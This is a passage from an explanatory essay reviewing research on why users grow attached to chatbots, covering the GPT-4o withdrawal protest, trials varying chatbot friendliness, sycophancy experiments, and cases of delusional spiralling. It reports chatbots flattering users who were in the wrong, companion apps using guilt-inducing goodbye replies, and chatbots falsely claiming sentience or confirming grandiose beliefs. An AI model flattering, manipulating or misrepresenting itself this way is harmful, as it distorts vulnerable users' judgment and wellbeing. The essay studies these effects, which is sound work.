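Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some posts did both.

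For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them by content, and 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked, such as its naturalness or empathy | 31% |
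| Users' rights, such as the right to choose | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The two most common reasons concern how the model treated people. Few of these categories have much to do with eloquence, although "the way it talked" might include some. The protest was also about who controlled the change. Lai found demands about rights in 52% of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% figure comes from only 31 posts, but it suggests that people can fight to keep a product for reasons other than loving it.

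Both collections overrepresent the most committed users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of ten posts each. People writing for an audience may also exaggerate their grief, and the users may have misjudged what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes the common complaint that the newer ones had less empathy.

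### Four weeks with a chatbot

People who protest about a chatbot chose to use it and may have been lonely before they started. To find out whether a chatbot creates attachment, researchers have to assign people to use one.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

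Most participants did not become dependent. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people. The study had no group that avoided chatbots, so the season could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made them both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

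People used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 with text. After adjustment for that time, those who heard the voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. The adjustment is questionable, because the voice itself probably caused some of the extra use. Still, the trial gives little evidence that an expressive voice alone makes people devoted to a chatbot.

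#### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They made five versions of a Llama model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The friendliest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and avoided any hint of a relationship.

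The researchers randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half discussed British politics. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference with friendly versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
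| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

So manner alone can create some attachment, even in people who didn't choose their chatbot and didn't find it any more useful. But the friendly versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the cold versions more. People also felt less understood over time, while their sadness at the end of conversations grew.

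Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants and estimate that friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. The comparison may be too strong, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad at a farewell without being dependent.

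The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. In a separate study, people who had talked with it only once were about half as likely to say goodbye. After four weeks, the friendly versions had not improved participants' emotional or social health.

In the trial, moderately friendly versions of the chatbot produced the most attachment. The friendliest put people off, much as beginners who overuse charismatic tactics can seem like parodies. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, though users clearly noticed the memory. Friendly versions without a memory also seemed more personal than they were. Attachment may depend less on being remembered than on feeling that someone is interested.

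#### Habit and loyalty

People return to things they aren't devoted to, such as word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar 21-day trial with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks later.

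Companion apps also pressure people to stay. An audit of six found that five used manipulative replies when users said goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested such replies, including "I exist solely for you, remember?", after a 15-minute chat. The replies kept people in the conversation longer, but staying out of guilt or curiosity is poor evidence of loyalty.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether within a year. The share may differ among the 743 who didn't reply.

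### The appeal of being agreed with

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

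The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

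| Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. This helps explain why they trusted it, since people value praise more when it comes from a neutral judge than from an admirer.

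In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the reply's tone separately from its content. Whether the reply agreed with people affected their judgment of the quarrel, but a warm, human-sounding tone had no detectably greater effect than a neutral, machine-like one. People trusted the reply more when told that a human wrote it, but it didn't influence them more.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison lacked a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told off. Perhaps the flattering chatbot left people about as sure as before and the critical one gave them doubts, which could also resolve the apparent conflict with the experiment in which an AI failed to make people surer of their political views.

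### Gurus, prophets and delusions

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot led people to believe outlandish things with great confidence. One of these people was Eugene Torres, an accountant who had first used a chatbot for office tasks.

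*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered harm from using chatbots. One user discussed drugs and supposed discoveries in physics with the chatbot, then tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions. Another had the chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality, and pasted the text into new conversations. One user, who loved the chatbot and believed it was sentient, died by suicide.

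More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After either side expressed love or friendship, conversations tended to continue for much longer. The researchers selected these users because they had been harmed, so the figures don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available rates, based on an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude validated users' grand claims about their spiritual identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users also rated conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm more favorably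 than average.

In another group of conversations, users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "I submit". Some of this was probably sexual or dramatic role-play, since other titles included "daddy" and "owner". The figure of one in 1,000 is also a share of conversations, not of people, and covers far more than religion. There is no good estimate of how many users treat a chatbot as a spiritual guide.

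It is also uncertain how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 study of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, so delusions incorporated technology long before chatbots. Unlike that imaginary machine, however, a chatbot can reply to a person and agree with their delusion.

A simple calculation shows why agreement could matter even to someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. He believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each independent sign of agreement should double the odds. After five, they are

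(1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) to 9 = 32 to 9

or about 78%. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever he said, the five replies told him nothing and he should still be at 10%. His arithmetic is fine, but he has mistaken a flatterer for a judge.

The evidence that people spread a chatbot's message is mostly individual stories. The would-be church is a documented attempt, but Moore and colleagues don't describe any converts. The person who copied the ritual text was passing it to more chatbots, not to other people. A large movement of believers recruited by chatbots remains speculation.

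### How this differs from following a teacher

A charismatic teacher usually draws students towards a message. In several of the worst chatbot cases, the chatbot instead adopted the user's message. The user who tried to found a church was the prophet, and the chatbot was closer to a first disciple. Sharma and colleagues' examples of spiritual claims also concern the user's importance. The users who called an AI their guru are an exception, because they did want to be led.

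In more ordinary cases, attachment seems to come from being listened to and supported. Users of GPT-4o missed its comfort and understanding more than anything it had taught them, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people preferred the chatbot that took their side. A good teacher, by contrast, may tell a student that an essay is bad. A lecturer can also inspire devotion in a listener he has never noticed, which a chatbot conversation can't reproduce.

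Users also form the attachment individually. The followers of Weber's charismatic leader all shared that leader, whereas GPT-4o users were attached to different personas, such as Hugh for one user and Rui for another.

But private attachments can produce a public following. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit community for AI companions with 2.3 million members. The #keep4o posts had received 58 million views by the time Wu collected them, and about 11% of those with interpretable content concerned petitions and other collective action. The people posting under the hashtag recognised one another, defended the same model against critics and, in August 2025, helped to change a large company's decision.

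The users, not GPT-4o, organised all of this. They found one another through a shared loss and wrote their own demands. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* nevertheless warned that the attachment is itself a safety problem, because a model that people love is harder for its maker to withdraw.

An AI can also imitate an audience. In Sasaki's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people joined a typed conversation with two AI agents, one arguing for a view and the other playing a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the other listener was persuaded and less when it resisted. The effect was greatest when the conversation began with an icebreaker. Designers may therefore be able to give chatbots the audience they now lack, although one simulated listener is very different from a full lecture hall.

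### Whether attached users are easier to persuade

A devoted student may take a teacher's word on a subject they have never discussed, and there are some signs that users attached to a chatbot do the same. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users of companion chatbots came to depend on them for advice after repeated support. Kirk and colleagues' friendly versions also raised the belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points after a month, but not after a single conversation. However, that belief is about the chatbot itself, and the friendly versions had been claiming feelings and experiences all along.

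Experiments that vary warmth in a single conversation give little support to the assumption. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued against doing so. Every version used the same arguments, but some added greetings, praise and emojis, some explained the arguments with comparisons from the person's job or hobbies, and some did both.

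The plain assistant persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or personal comparisons made it less persuasive, and adding both made it only about as persuasive as the plain one. With every version, most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 360 people one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The personalities changed how people felt about the chatbot but had no clear effect on what they decided to give. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to donate more to them.

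In both experiments, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded. Trust may have made them easier to persuade, or they may have come to trust the chatbot because they found its case convincing. Changing the chatbot's manner did not increase persuasion by increasing trust.

A few emojis do not create a friendship, and none of these people had known the chatbot for more than a few minutes. The eight-week covert experiment gave users time to get used to a chatbot, but it tested hints on one topic rather than advice from a trusted companion. A direct test would randomly assign people to a friendly or a cold chatbot for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then have each chatbot make the same case on a subject it had never raised. If the friendly chatbot changed more minds, especially among the people who would miss it, chatbots would have something like a teacher's influence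 over a loyal student.
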